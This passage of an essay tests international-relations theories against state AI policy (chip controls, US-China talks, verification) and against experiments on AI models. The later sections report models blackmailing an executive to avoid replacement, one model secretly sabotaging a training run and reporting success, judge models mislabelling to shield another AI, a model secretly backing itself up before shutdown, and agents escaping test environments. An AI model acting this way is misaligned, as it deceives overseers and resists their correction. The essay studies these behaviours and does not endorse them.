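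Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, offers the best evidence on how far the damage has spread. He estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute in which either side has used or threatened force during the past two decades. New disputes are extremely rare once a border has gone twenty years without one, partly because trade, policing and taxation come to depend on everyone knowing where the border is.

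Schultz also reports an experiment by Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, in which Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified. So one violation can make another seem more acceptable. Schultz still thinks widespread challenges to settled borders are the least likely outcome.

The norm seems weaker than it was, but most borders don't depend on it alone. The next few years may help distinguish between the explanations. If American backing for the norm kept large conquests rare, they should become more common as that backing fades. If states were mainly afraid of a damaging war, large conquests should stay rare and small seizures should continue.

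### Whether treaties restrain states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the obvious test for institutionalism, because it commits states to give up the most powerful weapons in existence and lets inspectors check. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea has withdrawn in fifty years. No country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

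That could be because the treaty works, or because the states that signed it did not want nuclear weapons. If the treaty had no effect and only uninterested states joined, members would still pursue weapons much less often than non-members. A government that does want them has good reason to hide it, so researchers cannot find out by asking.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, and used this and other characteristics to match members with similar non-members. A country outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six had associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

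CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but notes that matching can account only for differences researchers can measure. An unmeasured difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. A realist could suggest one, such as a private American promise of protection. The evidence favours the view that the treaty restrains some states, but does not show how much of the nearly sixfold difference is due to the treaty.

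### Why arms control is rare

If arms control treaties can work, their rarity is odd. States spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, and most pairs of rivals could in principle agree to keep the same military balance while spending less. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that a state can dispel its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

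They argue that inspections have to meet two requirements. They must reveal enough to deter cheating, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to exploit what it has learned in an arms race. The first requirement can be illustrated with simplified numbers. Suppose a secret weapons programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, success is worth 40, and a period's work costs 1. The programme then brings an expected gain of 3. The agreement is worth 10 to the state, which loses it if inspectors detect the work or if the weapon succeeds and everyone sees it. If the chance of detection is t, cheating does not pay when

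10 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 3

so t has to be at least 22%. If the programme had a 20% chance of success in each period, t would have to be at least 63%.

If inspectors who could catch more than half of all cheating would also learn enough secrets to make an attack attractive, the states could reach a deal on the slower weapon but not on the faster one. Weapons are also harder to limit when they resemble civilian goods or when a state makes them at the same sites as its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect large warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons.

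However, their model allows a deal even on a decisive weapon if inspections reveal all cheating and nothing else. The inspecting state would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This is an important exception to the pessimism about decisive victories, because the deal does not depend on having time to punish a cheater later.

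Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on government documents and histories from three settings:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.
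- **Between the world wars.** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count while they were being built, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how few supplies it had, which might have led France to doubt its promise of help against Germany.
- **The Cold War.** Satellites made it possible to check the missile limits agreed in 1972 without inspectors. A 1987 treaty banned mobile missiles that satellites could miss, and the two sides accepted inspections once the Americans had devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

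These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, which shows how important the cases are but not how much of the spending the problem caused. Gorbachev was also changing Soviet policy in many other ways at the time of the 1987 treaty, which could explain it instead. But the documents show that officials worried about exactly this problem before they knew how the talks would end, and that is better evidence than a theory's fit with the results.

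The record supports the institutionalist claim that rivals keep to limits they can check, even while they distrust each other, and the realist claim that such limits are hardest to get in security. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that arms control remains rare but that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make it possible.

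### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence can explain why the superpowers did not use them on each other, but not so easily why the United States did not use them on countries that had none. Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and concluded that leaders had come to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate, whatever they might achieve. She called this a nuclear taboo. If she is right, a norm can restrain the strongest state even in matters of security, its main concern.

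Survey experiments suggest that the American public, at least, does not share the taboo. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to work, but about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, if the alternative was a ground war that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

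Tannenwald's evidence is mainly about leaders who would have to order a nuclear strike, while survey respondents bear no such responsibility. Presidents also had practical reasons for restraint, including the anger of allies and the precedent a strike would set. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that public revulsion alone would stop a leader who thought a nuclear weapon was by far the best tool. A taboo on some use of AI would face the same test when breaking it seemed most useful.

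### Whether realism can be wrong

Many realists have an answer to each of these findings, which their critics see as part of the problem. Vasquez, a political scientist who has spent much of his career testing realism, thinks it has mostly degenerated as a research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts, and degenerating if they only explain away old failures. Vasquez argues that realists took balancing by states as confirmation of the theory, then produced new versions to explain why some states left balancing to others or joined the stronger side.

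Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik made a related complaint in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), arguing that many realists were explaining events by leaders' perceptions, domestic politics or international institutions, all of which belong to rival theories. Stephen Walt, for example, holds that states balance against threats, not just power, and counts aggressive intentions as part of a threat. This explains why Canada does not arm against the United States, but a liberal or a constructivist could explain it the same way.

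Waltz replied to Vasquez that his theory predicts a strong tendency to balance, not that every state will do so every time. He also denied that the failure of one realist theory discredits the others. Both points are fair, but a tendency has to appear across many cases, and in the history that Kaufman and colleagues studied, the tendency to balance was too weak to prevent hegemony.

Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, attempts a more thorough repair of realism. He starts from Mearsheimer's failed prediction that intense rivalry would return to Western and Central Europe after the Cold War. Realists also struggle to explain why great powers gamble so recklessly if they want security. Rendall returns to Waltz's idea of selection and argues that Waltz misjudged what it selects for. Survival is easy enough that states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea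 manage it, but becoming a great power and remaining one is hard. Sweden stopped competing for great-power status and had three centuries of relative calm, while Prussia kept taking risks and rose to dominate Europe for a time. The great powers are therefore the states whose beliefs and institutions made them expand, whether or not expansion made them safer.

Selection also works inside states. Voters in a democracy bear the burden of war and tend to choose cautious leaders, so Rendall expects the spread of democracy to produce more states that mainly want security. This explains the peace in Western Europe while keeping the idea of competition.

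This clever repair makes a testable prediction that authoritarian great powers will gamble more than democratic ones. However, Rendall also attributes America's wars to an expansionist outlook that helped it rise. If he explains a democracy's restraint by selection at home and its aggression by selection abroad, he needs a way to predict which will prevail. He suggests that this depends on how severe the competition is at each level, which is hard to measure.

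The other schools have the same weakness. An institutionalist can blame any broken treaty on poor monitoring, and a constructivist can blame any war on the wrong identities. The remedy is to state the prediction before the result is known. If someone would take a signed AI treaty as proof that it suited strong states, and a failed one as proof that states cannot trust each other, they have not made a prediction.

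## Which theory fits the conduct of states and companies on AI

Governments have treated advanced AI as a matter of national security for only a few years, and two countries account for most of what has happened, which is a small sample for judging three theories. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, and each case had a 60% chance of turning out as it did if the first is right and a 40% chance if the second is. Three independent cases would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to 77%. But three decisions by one president about one rival are not independent, and if they amount to a single case, the probability rises only to 60%.

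### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed weaker versions for China that fell just under the limits, and that the government changed the limits in 2023 to cover those too. The stated aims were to keep the American lead and slow China down. The United States gave up export revenue to hold back a rival, which is the behaviour realists describe as seeking relative gains.

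In January 2025 the outgoing US administration divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Eighteen partner countries could buy chips freely, most others faced limits, and a third group that included China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused. North Korea is far behind in AI development, so American officials were evidently judging intentions as well as capabilities. That fits constructivism, but it also fits Stephen Walt's version of realism, which counts aggressive intentions as part of a threat.

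The Trump administration's next moves are harder for realism to explain. After dropping the three-group scheme, it lifted licence requirements on chip-design software in July 2025, when China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. In August it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 for 25%, under a policy that took effect in January, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026).

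The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. That is more than twice the equivalent of about 390,000 that China's own factories would make in 2026. A government that believed AI was a decisive prize would hardly sell its rival that much computing power for a quarter of the revenue.

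One defence of the sales is realist. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because a ban gives China a reason to build its own. On this view, the controls were strengthening China. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial explanation: American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. China also had leverage through its rare earths. All three factors probably contributed to the sales, but only Sacks's argument is about the balance of power.

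China's response fits realism better than anything the United States did. Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their main obstacle. Yet according to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that few orders had arrived. China seems to have turned down chips its companies badly wanted to avoid depending on a rival, which is what Waltz means by self-help. The policy also protected the Chinese chipmaker Huawei from competition and gave Beijing something to bargain with, so security may not have been the only motive.

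The United States tightened its chip controls again with a rule of 16 November 2026, which requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers to identify who is using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule followed a scandal over a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions on that company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Realism explains why the United States controls chips at all, but it explains much less about when it tightens or loosens the controls. Since 2025, that timing has depended on trade talks, lobbying and a scandal.

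### American companies and Chinese models

While the government was restricting chips, American companies were adopting Chinese models, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies like the models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. The chairmen call this a security risk that would take years to undo, and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

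Realism is a theory about how states behave, so a company's choice to buy the cheapest good product does not refute it. But a realist would expect the government to stop these purchases, as it stopped the chip sales, and so far the chairmen have only made recommendations. If Congress ignores those recommendations while the models keep improving, that will be evidence against realism.

The case also fits constructivism poorly. American engineers use Chinese models even though officials in Washington may see China as an enemy. Their employers also have less to fear than a country that depends on a foreign gas supplier, because China cannot switch off a model that runs on an American company's own computers. But China could stop releasing new models, and a model might contain hidden flaws.

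### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent later said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

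At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

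All of this fits the realist prediction that rivals will accept limits that barely weaken them. No government wants a weapon that can start a war by itself, so promising to keep humans involved gives up almost no advantage today. That would change if an army that waited for human approval began losing to one that didn't, and only then would keeping the promise be much of a test of realism. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, on the same day that Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

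An institutionalist would see the alert channel as the beginnings of an institution. If an AI system escaped and began attacking banks in both countries, a quick warning would help both, and neither would gain much advantage over the other. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also keep quiet about an incident that revealed how advanced its systems were. Institutionalists expect cooperation to last where each side can check on the other, and these agreements do not provide for that.

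In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson 2026), and the autumn's meetings did not produce one. The meetings may have happened as much because of the trade truce as because of any concern about AI, since tariffs, rare earths and chips were under negotiation at the same time.

### Declarations and laws

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

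A realist would have predicted that the two leading powers would not sign. But the signatories gave up so little that their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a limit that required them to give up a lot. Realism also cannot explain why Microsoft signed and Google did not, because that depends on the companies' own strategies.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Proponents of each theory can now predict the outcome, though the call itself is not yet evidence for any theory because Guterres cannot force states to act. A realist should expect any framework to leave the American and Chinese governments free to do what they like with their most advanced systems.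 An institutionalist should expect it to start with whatever is easiest to check. The realist prediction will be wrong if both powers let independent inspectors into their leading AI projects by November 2027.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

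Companies that want European customers therefore do not operate under anarchy, even when they compete across borders. The fine alone may not deter them. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk at most €900 million, a small sum if it expects to gain a decisive advantage. Losing the European market would hurt it more. Some lawyers also argue that the law's exemption for research covers the testing of unreleased models. A realist might add that Europe can accept strict rules because its own companies are not in the lead.

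### A company that stopped

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its rivals carried on during the pause. Under the simplest version of the race argument, a company would not stop alone, because doing so only helps its competitors.

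The pause lasted eleven days, though, which is about an eighth of a three-month lead. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since an escaped model would first embarrass the company that made it and might expose it to lawsuits. It didn't need to trust its rivals to act on those reasons. The episode is evidence against the claim that competitors never slow down for safety, but it does not show that a competitor would give up its lead.

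### Whether talk of a race creates the race

Constructivists could reply that these cases all start after American officials had come to think of AI as a race. Without that belief, the officials might not have restricted chips, and China might not have hurried to replace them. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and warned of neglected safety and a higher chance of conflict.

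Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, later made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, which he and three co-authors published in April 2026, traces who promoted it, and one of them summarised the findings for Transformer:

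- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
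- In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal.

This is good evidence that companies found the story useful. But if they told it because it brought them contracts and kept regulators away, their interests explain the talk, and the talk may have mattered less than the lobbying behind it. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' talk with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. This explanation is more a theory of domestic politics than a constructivist one.

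The order of events also weakens the claim that American talk started the race. Washington became alarmed in 2017, in response to a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. China had adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014. Chinese leaders later redoubled their efforts in response to export controls as well as speeches. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which each American restriction provokes a stronger Chinese response. Defensive realists would call this a security dilemma, which can be explained without a special theory about narratives.

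There is some direct evidence that words affect policy debates. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes how the race narrative could do harm by weakening people in the other country who would prefer restraint.

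### Whether China is racing

People who disagree about whether China is racing often mean different things by a race. Transformer makes a good case that the Chinese government has not publicly committed itself to a race for superintelligence. Its main AI strategy does not mention AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its latest five-year plan says only that China will explore paths to general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

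Export controls limit how many good chips Chinese companies can buy, so low Chinese spending may reflect a lack of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government planning a secret project would also have no reason to announce it in a five-year plan.

China is clearly competing seriously to make good AI, since American companies use its models, and to do without American chips. But the argument that the United States must race because China will build superintelligence regardless requires evidence about the Chinese government's intentions, and the public record does not provide it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might still feel compelled to race if the United States acts as though China is already racing.

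In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong article *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders dismiss superintelligence as an American fantasy.

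The essay could point towards either restraint or racing because, as Aschenbrenner argued, a government that fears AI may also want the advantage it would bring. It would be better evidence of restraint if China followed it with limits on its own developers that rivals could verify.

### Why great powers fail to treat a shared threat as shared

If AI could escape everyone's control, the United States and China face a common threat, and realists expect rivals to cooperate against one. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why rivals so often fail to do so. He used Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's concept of securitisation, in which leaders persuade people that something threatens their survival and justifies emergency measures. The group to be protected is usually the nation. When it is a larger group, such as humanity, the process is called macrosecuritisation.

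In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Sears argued that a danger to humanity gives the great powers a reason to act together, but that when they are rivals, their leaders tend to see the same danger as a reason to protect the nation, usually by getting the dangerous technology first. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. It wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared what the other might do in the meantime, and both ended up with thousands of warheads.

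This explanation combines realism and constructivism. Rivalry makes the national story attractive, but leaders still choose which story to tell, and their choice affects what their rivals do.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall and his co-authors add lock-in as a reason that would apply even without much rivalry. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, they argue that a technology becomes harder to give up once people rely on it. They also blame complacency, because the absence of a nuclear war so far has led governments to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

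If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one, so 80 quiet years are weak evidence of safety. Over a century, the chance of at least one war would be 63%. Similarly, a government might rely on powerful AI systems for years without a disaster and conclude too soon that someone had solved the problem of controlling them.

People's beliefs about AI largely determine whether they see a shared threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, the second expects superintelligence to escape control, and the third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the world order. Only the second group has an obvious reason to treat the danger as common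 to all. The first group expects AI to become just as powerful, but assumes that its makers will be able to control it.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi has called for keeping it under human control. Sears's theory would predict little cooperation between them, and so far there has been little. But a leader who doubts that the threat exists would also refuse to cooperate, even with a close ally. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see what two rivals do once both governments believe in the danger.

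The Montreal Protocol shows that rival states can act together. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it in 1987, during the Cold War, to protect the ozone layer. However, companies were already developing substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody expected refrigerants to provide a military advantage.

### How to verify an AI agreement

Even two governments that both feared AI would want to know whether the other was keeping its promises. Most proposals for checking start with chips, because training an advanced model takes a great many of them and only a few factories can make them. An inspection system would have roughly four parts:

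1. Count the advanced chips as they leave the factory.
2. Keep track of where they go, and check that they are still there.
3. Check what they are doing, without learning the owner's secrets.
4. Look for hidden data centres, using satellites, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers.

Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest of these. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched the record.

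Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. This works only if the country cannot tamper with the snapshots or guess which chips the inspectors will pick. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never declared, so counting chips at the factory and searching for hidden data centres matter just as much.

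The third part faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control, where inspections had to reveal cheating without revealing too much else. A state might refuse to let a rival examine chips that also run its military systems. One solution would be a device that reports only whether a rule has been broken, like the sensor that made inspections acceptable under the 1987 missile treaty. Nobody has yet shown that such a device would satisfy both the United States and China.

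Most progress so far has been on locating chips, and it comes from export controls, not from an agreement. According to CNAS, Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make location checks possible, and American senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track exported chips. But a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it over the internet, and CNAS considers it virtually impossible to keep forbidden users out that way. American officials have also struggled to inspect licensed buyers in China, the Congressional Research Service notes. China has raised security concerns about the H20 chip, and a tracking system that one side imposes on the other is likely to look like spying.

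Verification also gets harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a forbidden system needed 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would need only about 3,000 after five years. Inspectors might miss a data centre that fits in a warehouse, even if they can find one the size of a small town.

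## Which theory fits the behaviour of AI systems

Researchers can run the same crisis a hundred times with an AI system and change one detail, whereas nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different Soviet leader. Experiments should therefore be a better way than history to test the theories against each other. But few researchers have designed experiments for that purpose, and a single scenario often contains a threat, a goal and a strong hint about what to do next, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the system's behaviour.

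Nearly all the evidence concerns large language models, which learn by predicting text and are then trained further to behave as assistants. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as email and code editors.

### What models do when cornered

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, is the experiment closest to the substitution test. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the best-known version, Alex learns that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he is having an affair, but it receives no instruction to blackmail him.

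The researchers varied whether emails announced that a new model would replace Alex that day or made clear that nothing would replace it. They also varied whether Alex had a goal that clashed with the company's plans, such as serving American interests at a firm that was becoming more global.

| | Alex will stay | A new model will replace Alex today |
|---|---|---|
| **No clash of goals** | No model did harm | Some models did harm |
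| **Clash of goals** | Some models did harm | Nearly all models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs |

When Alex was safe but its goal conflicted with the company's, reassurance did not remove its motive to act against the company. Those models resemble the burglar who steals because he wants the goods, rather than the frightened shopkeeper. In most of these runs the prompt supplied the goal, so the result mainly shows that models can take an assigned goal too far.

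The case with a threat but no clash of goals is more interesting for realism. The new model was an improved version with the same priorities, so it would still do the company's work, probably better. Under instrumental convergence, Alex has little reason to resist it. A model that does harm anyway seems to treat its own survival as a goal, which is what structural realists assume about states. It may also be acting out a familiar story about a machine that resists being shut down.

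Models in identical situations behaved very differently. Facing both the threat of replacement and the clash, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. In a more artificial scenario, where the model could bring about Kyle's death, LawAI, a legal think tank, reports that the rate at which models did so ranged from 94% for DeepSeek-R1 to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7. LawAI attributes the models' conduct to the threat of replacement, but every model faced that threat, so it cannot explain why their behaviour differed.

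The researchers had also removed the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. Models generally preferred ethical options when they had any. The rates therefore measure how models behave when they see no ethical alternative, and are little evidence of how often they would seek power unprompted.

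### Newer models and other motives

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the most striking failures came from models that had moral objections to their work. In one fictional project, Gemini 3.1 Pro was assisting researchers who were about to train another model. Gemini believed the training would stop that model from withdrawing its consent, but it had objected and been overruled. In one run, it secretly replaced a key file with zeros, let the training finish and reported success.

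Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though all ten sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team. With only 20 runs per model, one that sabotaged its work 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of showing no sabotage.

Gemini was protecting another AI rather than itself, so this was hardly self-help in Waltz's sense. Something similar happened when Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in every case it had refused, for instance to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

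The judges' labels depended on how the prompt said they would affect training. When the prompt warned that the correct label would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the prompt said that the wrong label would do this instead, the rate was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11% of the time under the original warning, but the cases involved values that Claude models hold strongly, so they are a poor basis for comparing companies.

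The judges may have been trying to preserve their own values, one of the aims Bostrom lists, or they may have objected to surveillance. Their written reasoning contains both ideas. Either motive weakens the hope that AI systems would balance against one another, because an AI that shares the values of the system it is watching may cover for it.

One simulated shutdown looks more realist. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, but it first copied its memory files to a public blog. When the operator objected, it removed its public request that readers copy the files and made a secret backup. This is close to what Waltz means by self-help. But it is a single case that researchers found by searching for failures, and they do not say how often it happens.

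That scenario is based on a real incident in which an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The rejection threatened the agent's work but not its existence.

The escapes from test environments that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 do not by themselves show why the agents broke out. An agent might break out to fetch something it needs and then return to its task, or it might hide a copy of itself and avoid attention. Only the second behaviour would look much like a state providing for its own security, so whether these incidents support realism depends on what the agents did once they were out.

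### A nuclear crisis without a referee

Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries under anarchy. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an early experiment of this kind by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues from 2024. The models could exchange private messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began peacefully. Several models tended to escalate.

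The most detailed recent study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, the models playing the two leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

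In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often leaders used nuclear weapons, because two of the options above that level are threats. Still, in more than 600 decisions, no leader chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground.

The game's rules make this weaker support for offensive realism than it appears. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and mutual restraint earned nothing. The game could not produce a security dilemma between two states that both preferred peace, because the scoring gave them no reason to prefer it.

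The instructions also pushed the models toward realist behaviour. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In others, they were warned that backing down would encourage challengers everywhere. Payne finds that rising powers seized their chances in every game about a shift in power, but Claude mentions in its reasoning that it had been told the opportunity might not come again. The models were following realist instructions, so their behaviour doesn't show that they discovered realism for themselves.

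Payne considers the results a challenge to structural realism, because the players mattered more than their circumstances. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

Waltz could accept much of this, since his theory relies on selection and doesn't require every state to behave alike. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. But the scoring rewarded escalation, so that result partly reflects how Payne designed the game.

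### Deadlines, promises and rules

Institutionalists expect cooperation to weaken when both sides know their interaction will soon end. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits this well. In games with no deadline, the furthest it typically escalated was moving nuclear weapons towards the front. In games with a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening cities, and it won six out of eight. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20.

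However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, and in some of them defeat would destroy the country's government. Payne accepts that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the rest of the scenario. The other games also had a known limit of 40 turns.

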